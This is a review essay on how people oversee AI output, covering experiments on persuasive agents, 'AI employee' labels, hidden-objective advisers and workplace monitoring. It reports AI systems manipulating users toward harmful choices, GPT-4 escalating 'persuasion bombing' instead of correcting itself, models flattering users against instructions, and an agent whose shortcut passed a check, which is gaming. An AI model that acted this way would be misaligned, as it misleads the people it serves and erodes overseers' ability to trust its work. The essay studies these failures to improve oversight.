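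The agents also helped. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. A blind review found severe errors of method or coding in 6 of those 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with Claude Code. The median analyst took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the 11 chose their own group, they may have differed from the others in skill or care, so this comparison is much weaker than one based on random assignment. Still, an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might well get more errors.

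The analyst with the 40-minute plan may have found the agent's argument convincing, or he may have just wanted to finish. We can't tell which from hearing him repeat the argument afterwards, because people asked to justify a choice will give whatever reasons come to mind. A follow-up could give the same analysts a similar problem a week later without the agent. Analysts it had persuaded should still have its preferences, and those who had only gone along with it should return to their own.

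Other features of the task probably enlarged the effect. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might do so less insistently. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and Cornelißen notes that just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Ruth has read hundreds of loan applications and starts each file with more opinions than these analysts had about the cooperative. She may be harder to sway, though 60 per cent of the analysts who had an opinion gave it up when the agent objected.

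The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced the plan. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which no reasonable choice of statistics would remove, but more for the recommendation, where a slightly different method could bring the *p*-value of 0.069 below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. It had little to gain by exaggerating how readily professionals give way to Claude, so company bias is less of a concern for the main result than for the comparison in which Claude's users made fewer errors. But Anthropic designed the task, wrote the agent's instructions and decided to publish, so a team with no stake in Claude should run the same trial with several developers' agents.

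### The same document under three labels

What an employer calls an AI system can influence reviewers before the system has produced any work. Some companies now give AI agents job titles and performance reviews and list them on organisation charts beside the staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Participants had to have managerial responsibilities and review documents in their field at least four times a year.

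The team then gave managers five documents containing planted errors to review and sign off. Managers in human resources received job descriptions, and those in finance received budgets. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, and only their stated origin varied at random. Some managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, some that they came from an "AI employee", and others that they came from a human employee. The researchers recorded how many errors managers caught, whether they asked for further review, how confident they felt and whom they held responsible. Unlike the farm analysis, this task had right answers, so if one group caught fewer errors, it would have checked the documents less well.

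Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter because it affects whom people blame for mistakes. A manager who uses a tool, such as a spreadsheet, regards the result as her own work and checks it before signing. If an employee produced it, she is supervising someone else's work, and mistakes seem to be that person's. A firm can discipline or retrain a human employee, but penalties such as docked pay don't work on an AI agent. The researchers call this mismatch an "accountability wedge", meaning that people feel the system is responsible although only people can answer for the result. One manager they interviewed said of an AI system's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

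In the full sample, the labels made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the drafts caught errors at a rate 7 percentage points lower (16 per cent in relative terms) than those who thought an AI tool had written them. They asked for further review 22 percentage points more often (44 per cent in relative terms). They also assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

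The relative and absolute figures together imply the starting levels. If 7 points is 16 per cent of the rate under the "tool" label, these managers caught about 44 per cent of the errors under that label and about 37 per cent under the other. Requests for further review rose from about 50 to 72 per cent. Even under the "tool" label, experienced managers missed more than half the errors in documents they were signing.

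Whether the organisation ends up worse off depends on the second reviewer. Suppose she catches 44 per cent of the errors left in the documents she receives, and managers pass documents on regardless of how many errors they have missed. Under the "tool" label, the two reviewers together catch about 56 per cent of errors. Under the "employee" label, the first reviewer catches fewer errors but passes on more documents, and the total is about 57 per cent, so the firm pays for much more reviewing with almost no gain. If the label makes the second reviewer less careful too, so that she also catches only 37 per cent, the total falls to about 54 per cent. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is accountable for each agent's work and setting review standards so that managers don't pass documents on instead of reading them.

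### Why the subgroup result needs care

A finding that appears only in part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke. If a researcher checks ten unrelated subgroups with no real effect, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The risk is much lower if the researcher named the subgroup in advance. Wiles and colleagues registered the experiment and give a reason to expect the effect in this group, namely that "AI employee" is an empty phrase in a firm that doesn't use it. That reason is most convincing if the registered plan already singled out these managers, because almost any subgroup result seems plausible in hindsight.

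The null result and the subgroup result can both be true. If the label lowers error detection by 7 points among 23 per cent of managers and has no effect on the rest, the average fall is only 1.6 points, which even a fairly large experiment could miss. But if everyone surveyed took part, the subgroup contained only about 290 managers, or fewer than 100 for each label, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than 7 points.

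Each manager saw a randomly chosen label, so the label is a credible cause of the difference within the subgroup. The chart's role is less clear, because firms were not randomly assigned to list AI agents on their charts. The firms that did so were larger and more often in technology or financial services, and their managers used AI more and were more enthusiastic about it. Any of these differences might explain why the label mattered there. A company could test the chart directly by listing an agent on the charts of some randomly chosen teams and comparing how well teams with and without the listing check its work.

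The paper is a draft marked preliminary and dated 13 March 2026, so its figures may change. Three of its four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, though the finding complicates that business more than it promotes it. For now, the experiment supports the modest conclusion that calling an AI system an employee may weaken checking in firms where the title is official. It shows little sign of this effect elsewhere.

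### Advisers with a hidden objective

Unlike the previous two trials, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* tested AI systems instructed to lead people into bad decisions. Each of the 233 participants, all members of the public, worked through three imaginary situations, either about money or about emotional problems. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers tested a neutral adviser, a second with a hidden objective, and a third that added persuasion tactics from psychological research.

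In the emotional situations, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to the second adviser and in 12.8 per cent after talking to the neutral one. For the financial situations, the figures are 61.4 and 28.3 per cent in the results section but 62.3 and 35.8 per cent in the abstract, so the gap was about 33 or 27 points. The hidden objective also made participants less likely to switch to the best financial option, which they did in 5.3 per cent of cases with the second adviser and 31.7 per cent with the neutral one.

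The tactics had almost no additional effect on people's choices. The third adviser moved people to a harmful option in 59.6 per cent of financial cases and 41.5 per cent of emotional ones, nearly the same rates as the second adviser, which had only an objective. The tactics may also have made the adviser's motive easier to notice. In the financial cases, 28.9 per cent of the people who talked to the third adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the second and none for the neutral one. An organisation that screens its AI tools for known manipulation techniques could therefore pass a tool that does as much harm without them.

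The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, which may have made participants easier to sway. Participants were also deciding for themselves and had no duty to check the adviser. A reviewer who expects faults might resist better. But only about one participant in eight noticed anything odd about the second adviser's financial advice, and a reviewer who doesn't suspect an adviser has no reason to resist it.

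### Flattery and trust

The adviser given a set of tactics mostly used pleasant ones. In emotional conversations, 45.8 per cent of its replies tried to make the participant feel good, while 5.1 per cent used guilt. It had no more influence than the adviser without the tactics, so the trial gives no sign that pleasantness made it more persuasive. This is weak evidence about flattery, however, because the other adviser may also have been pleasant without being told to.

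AI systems often praise people even when instructed not to. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a randomised trial in which people thought through their career plans. Some talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered the same questions in a written survey. The agent had instructions not to flatter participants and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It did follow rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length.

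People who used the agent ended up more doubtful and less committed to their career plans than people who filled in the survey. Harari attributed the doubt to repeated questioning rather than to the praise. The survey asked about each decision once, whereas the agent asked again whenever someone hesitated, and the people it asked most often ended up the most doubtful. That link is a correlation, because the experiment randomised who talked to the agent but not how often it repeated a question. People who were already unsure would have hesitated more and so been asked more.

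An AI tool's instructions are poor evidence of how it behaves. Ruth's bank might require its loan tool to state doubts and avoid compliments, and the vendor might in good faith put both rules into the tool's instructions. Harari's results suggest that the bank should still read a sample of the conversations before believing that the tool follows either rule. Whoever reads them needs to look specifically for missing challenges, which are easy to overlook in a transcript.

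Neither trial varied praise on its own, so neither can show whether praise makes people trust a system more or check it less. It is clear enough from the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025 that users like flattering models, but a reviewer who enjoys a compliment might still catch the system's faults. Measuring the effect would take a trial in which all reviewers use the same tool, with the same errors, but it compliments one randomly chosen group on their judgement and addresses the others plainly.

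### Comparing argument, labels and flattery

The strongest evidence is on persuasion by argument. In one trial, an agent that made a one-sided case swayed professionals on most decisions where they had discretion, an effect of 72 points. In another, advisers with a hidden objective moved members of the public towards options that were bad for them, an effect of around 30 points. The trials differed in their participants, tasks and measures, so the smaller second effect doesn't establish that people resist more when an option is harmful, though they may.

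The evidence on labels is weaker and concerns a different failure. The managers read no argument for approving the documents. Those affected by the label caught fewer errors, whereas the analysts worked through a substantial problem and ended up with the agent's preferences. An organisation could detect a reviewer who has stopped looking closely by planting known errors among real documents, but this would miss analysts who have let an agent choose between two sound methods. Asking reviewers about themselves might help with labels, since managers who caught fewer errors under the "employee" label also said they felt less responsible. It would have helped little with the analysts, who were equally confident whether or not they had followed the agent throughout.

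In a real workplace, these influences occur together. A company may list an agent as a colleague on its organisation chart, and the agent may argue politely for its own work and praise the reviewer for catching errors. The "colleague" label may make the agent's argument more persuasive, or it may make the reviewer more suspicious. To find out, researchers would have to vary the label, the argument and the praise independently in the same trial.

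They would also have to run it for longer. The analysts spent about an hour with their agent, and the managers checked five documents. Ruth has used her tool for a year, and in that time she could have learned which of its arguments are weak, or stopped reading its arguments.

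## Observed sessions of professionals checking AI output

In the experiments, researchers decided in advance what an AI system would argue or how they would label its work. In observational studies, these depend on the system and the workplace. Researchers can see how a system replies when a professional doubts it, what she checks and how she explains the result to others, and they can keep observing for years. But they cannot see what the same person would have done with a different system. The people in the four studies below were consultants, scientists, loan officers and members of the public, and only the scientists had the job of checking an AI system's work.

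### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied staff at Boston Consulting Group who used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a business case. Each consultant had to recommend one of a fictional clothing company's brands for investment, using financial data on the company and notes from interviews with its managers. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the study tracked 72 consultants and logged 4,339 prompts. Many of the prompts questioned GPT-4's advice. Consultants checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or argued for another answer, according to State of AI, a briefing site for executives.

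The researchers sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. In appeals to credibility, GPT-4 presented itself as a reliable analyst by laying out its calculations, apologising for errors while calling them minor, or blaming the user, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". In appeals to logic, it offered comparisons and precise-looking figures. In appeals to emotion, it agreed with the consultant, echoed her wording and wrote of what "we" could achieve. The categories overlap, since Walsh lists apologies under credibility but also describes them as part of a more emotional style. Any count of each kind therefore depends on how the researchers coded such replies.

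GPT-4's replies changed as consultants persisted. At first it added statistics that supported its original recommendation, often more than anyone had requested. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort and openness, but kept the recommendation. If they still objected, it combined all of these appeals. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing". Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 attempts to validate GPT-4's answers and reports that the model escalated every time instead of correcting itself.

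Questioning an AI system helps a reviewer judge whether its answer is right only if the system responds differently when it is wrong. Suppose a consultant thinks a recommendation is as likely to be right as wrong. If the model defends 95 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, a firm defence should raise her confidence to 95/(95 + 20), or about 83 per cent. If it defends 90 per cent of its wrong answers, the same defence should raise her confidence only to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. In the second case she has learned almost nothing, though after reading a page of supporting figures she may feel that she has checked the recommendation.

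### Why some accounts give 244 consultants

The larger numbers come from a bigger experiment, in which 758 consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). About half did the brand case, and roughly two thirds of that half would have had GPT-4, or about 250 people. *3 ways to use AI* (Walsh) describes a companion study of 244 consultants who did the same case with GPT-4. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 for the persuasion study too. Most likely, 244 consultants did the case with GPT-4, and the persuasion study concentrated on the 72 who tried to validate its answers.

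The prompt counts are harder to reconcile. Briefly, a news summary site, reports nearly 5,000 interactions among the 244 consultants. If 72 of them wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, the other 172 averaged fewer than four. But the companion study found that 60 per cent of the 244 worked in constant back-and-forth with the model, so the 4,339 prompts may come from more people than the 72.

The bigger experiment also had a group without AI, which the persuasion study lacked. On the brand case, 84.5 per cent of consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the overview. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed a clue in the interview notes, and many consultants followed its recommendation. Access to GPT-4 therefore caused errors, but GPT-4's defence of its answers may not have caused them, because a consultant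 who never questioned the model could just as easily have accepted its wrong answer.

In the companion study, the most accurate consultants were the 14 per cent who did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 narrow questions. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. This group was more accurate than the larger group who worked with the model throughout and often challenged it. Fortune (2026) attributes their accuracy to keeping control of the analysis. But the group had only about 34 people, who chose their own way of working and may have been better analysts to begin with.

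### When a model should defend its answer

The education writer Downes (2026) doubts that the brand case has a correct answer, and compares GPT-4 to a business student defending her approach against a professor. The doubt is weak, because most consultants without AI reached the expected answer. The comparison is fairer, because some consultants' objections may have been mistaken, and a useful adviser should hold its position against those. To judge GPT-4's replies, researchers would have to separate the sound objections from the mistaken ones and check whether GPT-4 defended itself less often against the sound ones.

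They would also need a comparison group to measure the effect on the consultants. For example, half could receive GPT-4's usual replies and half only the relevant figures and the model's uncertainty. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether a consultant who accepted the recommendation after three exchanges would have accepted it anyway. Lifshitz told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one case and one model. She also attributes the escalation to a design meant to win and keep users. Transcripts alone can't establish that, and Downes suggests instead that the model imitated how people respond when asked to justify an answer.

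GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a replication with a current model. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models change position over several turns of argument, both when the argument would correct them and when it would mislead them. In contrast to the earlier result, it found a trend towards sycophancy, or giving way too readily, in newer models. If a model always gives way or never does, a reviewer can't learn from its response whether her objection is sound. The models in that study are also now more than a year old, so a company has to test its own system with objections it knows to be right and others it knows to be wrong.

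### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

A reviewer can miss a fault even if the AI system never argues with her. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do routine analysis in a way that scientists would accept. These scientists resemble overseers more closely than the consultants do, although they test agents for research and do not approve the agents' work for use.

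The laboratory mostly audits agents after they finish. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

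Suppose the light slows five flies by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 millimetres per second. The average is 5, and an agent that took the shortcut of copying the third fly's value would also report 5. If the third fly in the next batch slowed by 9 and the average was still 5, the agent would wrongly report 9. A reviewer who compared only the final number with the expected one would miss the shortcut in the first batch, and in ordinary research she wouldn't have an expected number.

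Reading the agent's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To produce the two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A reviewer who asks the agent for a summary saves time but relies on the system again, this time to describe what it did. Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

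Live monitoring could catch a mistake before later steps build on it, but the reviewer has to know what to look for while the agent is still working. Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, starts with a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. He then checks that the leg's speed and the record of when the fly was walking are aligned in time, because the labels are meaningless when the fly is standing still or grooming.

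These checks can miss labels that are off by a single video frame. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the plot looks right. If each swing or step lasts 20 frames, only about one label in 20 is wrong, because the rest move to a frame that should have the same label. A random spot check would probably find nothing, even though the timing of every step would be off by one frame.

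Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much guidance to give. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, which exposed its assumptions but left more room for mistakes. With a long prompt, the scientists supplied steps, file conventions and helper programs. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that such a prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Outside a test, a person who specifies every step has also done much of the work she wanted to delegate.

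The fieldwork covers one laboratory and a few selected episodes, so it can't show how often such faults occur. It also isn't fully independent of other research on agents, because Passi co-wrote the interview study with 17 developers and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues. Still, the episodes involved specialists who were looking for faults and had time to investigate, so a reviewer with a queue of other work would probably catch fewer faults.

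### Loan officers who answered for decisions they could not change

Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports research that followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. An AI system decided every loan application, and loan officers had to explain and justify its decisions to customers. The officers were not overseers in the sense used here, because they couldn't override the system.

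The system gave the officers a few bullet points for each rejection, which many officers struggled to understand. It might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Customers expected an expert, so officers were reluctant to admit they were confused. They hid the AI's part in the decision and offered familiar banking reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when the system had not used them.

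Customers noticed when an explanation didn't fit their finances, and some moved to another bank. The practice probably also hid faults from the bank. A customer who hears that her credit history is weak will dispute it, so the bank learns nothing from her complaint about the rule the system applied. If the officer had admitted that the decision made no sense to him, the customer could have asked for the real reason.

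Ruth can override her tool, unlike the officers in the German research. But if her manager discourages overrides, she may approve or refuse loans against her own judgement and then have to explain those decisions to applicants. After giving the same explanation 50 times, she may start to believe it. The research did not test whether this happened to the officers, and it had no comparison group who could override the system.

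The same researchers found that recruiters at a consumer goods company welcomed an AI tool that predicted which candidates would suit a job. They concluded that how employees respond to such tools depends largely on whom they answer to and whom they must convince. The two workplaces also differed in industry, system and period, so accountability may not be the only reason for the contrast.

### Conversations that users rated well

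GPT-4 resisted the consultants' objections, but an AI system can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors listed Anthropic, Claude's developer, as their affiliation. Claude models screened and rated the conversations for three risks: that users might form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions and take actions that depend on their values. The users were members of the public who mostly weren't checking anyone's work.

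Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. These ratings measure potential, because one conversation seldom shows what a person values or does next. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that a user had acted against her values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates may be higher, since few people return to a conversation to report regret.

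Where false beliefs were a risk, Claude agreed too strongly with a belief the user already held more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. The user then built on Claude's reply. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that a system is safe and asks an assistant to confirm it may mistake an agreeable reply for a second opinion.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up marks was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users' judgements or actions had departed from their own values, probably because users often expressed regret in those conversations. People marked the AI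 down when they noticed the harm, but it is hard for people to notice that a belief they hold is false.

This is a correlation, and a user might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The pattern held across subjects, so more generous ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it. User approval also doesn't necessarily affect training. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers for training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the rate of replies that supported these risks changed little.

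The study's low rates for technical work are only partly reassuring for reviewers. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe risk, about 8 per cent, while software development was below 1 per cent. But the ratings covered delusions, moral judgements and personal decisions, and help with technical tasks was classed as harmless. If an analyst let an agent choose between two sound statistical methods, that might therefore be rated as no risk, even though the choice could decide what her report recommends.

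### What observation adds to the experiments

The consultants' sessions support one result of the coin-flip trial, in which professionals followed their agent's randomly chosen preferences. Researchers had told that agent to argue for one side, which left open whether an ordinary system would do so. In the consultants' sessions, GPT-4 produced one-sided defences without such an instruction. Unlike the trial, however, these sessions didn't measure how far the AI changed people's choices.

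Reviewers in the laboratory also face a problem of volume, which has little to do with persuasion. The analysts in the trial spent about an hour on a task with four main choices, and the managers in the labelling experiment read five documents. An agent, by contrast, can write thousands of words of messages while producing one small answer, and the step that matters may be a single line. Even an entirely sceptical reviewer might miss it because she has no time to read everything.

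Volume may also wear people down. Randazzo told Walsh that a person might be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept an answer. None of the four studies measured tiredness, so it is a plausible but untested explanation for some of the approvals. Researchers could test it by planting similar errors early and late in a long session and seeing whether reviewers catch fewer of the late ones. Shorter sessions would help tired reviewers but do little for those the system has convinced.

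The German loan officers had to defend decisions after they were made, whereas participants in the experiments submitted their work and went home. Ruth may have to face the bakery's owner if she refuses the loan, or her manager if the loan fails. Expecting to explain herself could make her check more carefully, provided she can still change the outcome. The German officers couldn't change the decisions, so they could only try to make them sound reasonable.

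## Workplace systems that monitor people who work with AI

Many employees now work under software that records what they do and reports on it to their managers. Journalists, suppliers and a lawsuit documented several such systems in 2026. Most of the monitored employees have no duty to check AI, and no published study appears to have measured whether reviewers approve more faulty output when monitored this way. The cases show what employers can see, who supplies the tools and what consequences employees fear.

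### A score for every phone call

Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, uses an OpenAI model to score its staff's phone calls with customers. According to the Guardian's account, summarised in Rose (2026), *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*, the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the system covers dozens of staff and that the firm also uses the data to look for ways to raise sales.

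One employee told the Guardian that this felt different from "occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes", because the software analyses every word. The firm replied that the tool supports staff and makes no decisions, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). Rose reports that the firm has received no formal complaints and that a recent staff survey contained no criticism of the system. This is weak evidence that staff accept the system, because it was about two months old and the employee who objected spoke anonymously.

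The call handlers do not check AI as part of their job, but their managers need to, because someone has to notice when the software gives a good call a failing score. Suppose 30 employees each take 15 calls a day and the software makes 50 judgements about every call, or 22,500 judgements a day. Even if 98 per cent of the judgements are right and errors fall at random, about 64 per cent of calls will contain at least one wrong judgement. A manager who can listen to only a few calls will have to take most of the scores on trust, so the firm would have a new AI system that few people have time to oversee.

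Other employers have adopted similar tools for staff who don't review AI. Teachers at Multiverse, a British training company, described AI monitoring of their online classes as "remorseless". In 500 American restaurants, Burger King is piloting a headset assistant that can detect whether staff say "please" and "thank you". The company says it uses the results for coaching and does not score individuals on those phrases.

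### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The Next Web reported that the tool captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, and TechSpot reported that it covered more than 200 apps and websites. Because Meta builds AI models, the employees it records may include people who test or review those models.

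Meta wanted the recordings as training data. Its models were good at coding but still struggled with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, and the company hoped they would learn from recordings of people doing it. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that Meta told staff the data was "not used for any other purpose". On that account, the programme differed from Co-op's because it produced examples for a model rather than scores for managers.

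Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared the programme would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared Meta would use it to build systems to replace them. The signatories made up about 2 per cent of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees, but a larger share of the American employees whose computers it was recording. In June the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

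Later that month a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data. *Facebook employee data exposed in Meta's own surveillance program* (Bellamy, 2026) quotes press accounts of an internal security notice, which listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data" among the exposed material. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly accessed the data. It had paused the programme by 23 June, when *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported the decision. In September Business Standard described the programme as suspended but not cancelled, and reported that Meta would make it optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

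The exposure of prompts matters most for oversight. A safety tester's prompts reveal which faults she is looking for. If the team that built the model can read them, it can fix those faults before the test and leave similar ones in place, or press her to drop the matter. No evidence has emerged that anyone at Meta did this. But a promise to use data for only one purpose offers little protection if colleagues can open the data and use it for another.

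### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

In May 2026, Meta notified nearly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, that they would lose their jobs. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that 26 of those employees sued in July. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used AI systems to choose whom to lay off and that the choices fell disproportionately on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave.

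The systems named in the complaint would have given Meta a detailed picture of each person's work. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and email. It also lists AI agents trained on employees' own documents, and dashboards showing how many tokens each person used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, so the count measures how much someone uses AI. According to Wiessner, the plaintiffs also allege that performance reviews depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI.

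The plaintiffs object mainly that Meta kept counting their AI use while they were away. An employee who uses an AI assistant 40 times a month will log 240 uses in six months. If she spends three of those months on parental leave, she will log only 120, even though she uses the assistant just as often when she is at work. Dividing by the number of months worked would fix this, but the plaintiffs say Meta made no such adjustment.

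Careful review can also lower the count of AI use, and dividing by months worked would not correct for this. A reviewer who spends a week reading original documents instead of asking an assistant to summarise them uses as little AI that week as someone on leave. The plaintiffs include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, and their claim doesn't depend on whether any of them checked AI systems. But if a company did score its staff the way they describe, a reviewer who worked without AI would look unproductive.

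Meta denies the allegations. One of its human resources directors stated in a sworn declaration that business leaders, not AI, made the selections, using criteria such as job level, location, skills and past performance ratings. Both sides could be partly right. If past ratings already reflected AI adoption, as the plaintiffs allege, the software would have influenced the layoffs through any manager who relied on those ratings, even one who never consulted it.

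On 17 July the federal judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits of their case, but not that they were likely to win. He reasoned that damages or back pay could later compensate them for most of their losses, such as health insurance and unvested shares. Four plaintiffs held visas that depended on their jobs at Meta. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a law firm's summary of the order, reports that he treated the loss of immigration status as a different kind of harm and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

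The judge did not find that AI had chosen anyone. He had conflicting sworn statements and no tested evidence, and he left room to reconsider if the parties showed whether and how Meta had used AI. In October, Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) still described the case as a set of allegations and cited no later ruling. The dispute goes to private arbitration, so the public may never learn whether or how Meta used AI. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) identifies proof as the hard part of such cases, and employees rarely have the records they need.

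It is also unclear whether the keystroke scores in the complaint came from the Model Capability Initiative. Meta announced that programme to employees only in April, and the laid-off employees lost access to its systems on 20 May, so the programme could have supplied only a short record for most of them. The scores may have come from a separate system, or they may not have been used as the plaintiffs suspect.

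### Reports on how a team uses Claude

Meta built its recording tool itself, whereas Smart Reports come from Anthropic, the developer of the AI that the employees use. They are available in beta to organisations on Claude's enterprise plan, and an organisation has to switch them on. An administrator picks a team and a period of up to 28 days. Claude then reads a sample of the team's conversations with it and reports what the team did, what the work cost and what obstacles it met. Administrators can also let team leaders or department heads run the reports.

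In November 2026, Wilkins reported Anthropic's statement that the system anonymises sessions, but questioned how secure this would prove (*Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*). According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, a report replaces each name with "User" by default. The organisation's owner can turn on a setting that lets a manager reading the report reveal the names, so anonymity depends on the employer. The software logs each time a manager reveals them.

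Hiding names may not keep people anonymous in a small team. A manager can open most individual sessions and read a one-paragraph summary of each. If Ruth is the only reviewer at her bank who handles farms, a summary about a dairy's cash flow identifies her even without her name.

Anthropic tells employers not to use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. The log may discourage curiosity, but it can't record whether a manager remembered a session when she later decided on someone's pay. Claude also withholds summaries of sessions it identifies as being about certain topics, including health, union activity, whistleblower reports and feelings about a named person. Criticism of Claude is not on the list, so if an engineer used Claude to draft a memo on Claude's mistakes, a summary of that session could appear in her manager's report unless Claude classed the memo as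 whistleblowing.

A report could also help with oversight. One section covers "frictions", such as output that didn't match the request and work that had to go through repeated rounds. A manager might learn from it that an AI system keeps failing at a task, without any reviewer having to complain.

The same section classifies waiting for approval as a friction. Some approvals are pointless, but others are safeguards, such as a rule that a person must agree before an agent changes a customer's record. Another section identifies complex sessions partly by how long Claude worked on its own. A manager who read both might drop an approval step to let Claude work for longer, which would weaken oversight even though no reviewer's views had changed.

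Anthropic also suggests that customers take the reports into budget discussions as "evidence to renewals". The people deciding whether to keep paying for the product would then be reading an assessment of its value generated by the developer's own model. The figures could still be accurate, and the reports do include sessions that produced nothing usable, but a customer deciding whether to renew would want at least one measure of the product's value from another source.

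Other Claude tools give employers usage figures for individual employees. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* lists figures for each user, including conversations, messages sent and lines of code. The Claude Code usage report lists people by email address. Anthropic says its dashboard for administrators tracks how widely staff have adopted each feature and includes an option to survey them about their experience. With the individual figures, an employer could see who uses Claude least even if it kept Smart Reports anonymous.

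Counting how much code an AI contributes can make careless reviewers look better than careful ones. Suppose Claude writes 500 lines for each of two engineers. The first accepts them all after a quick look, while the second finds a flaw, keeps 100 lines and writes the rest herself. The first engineer would score 500 and the second 100.

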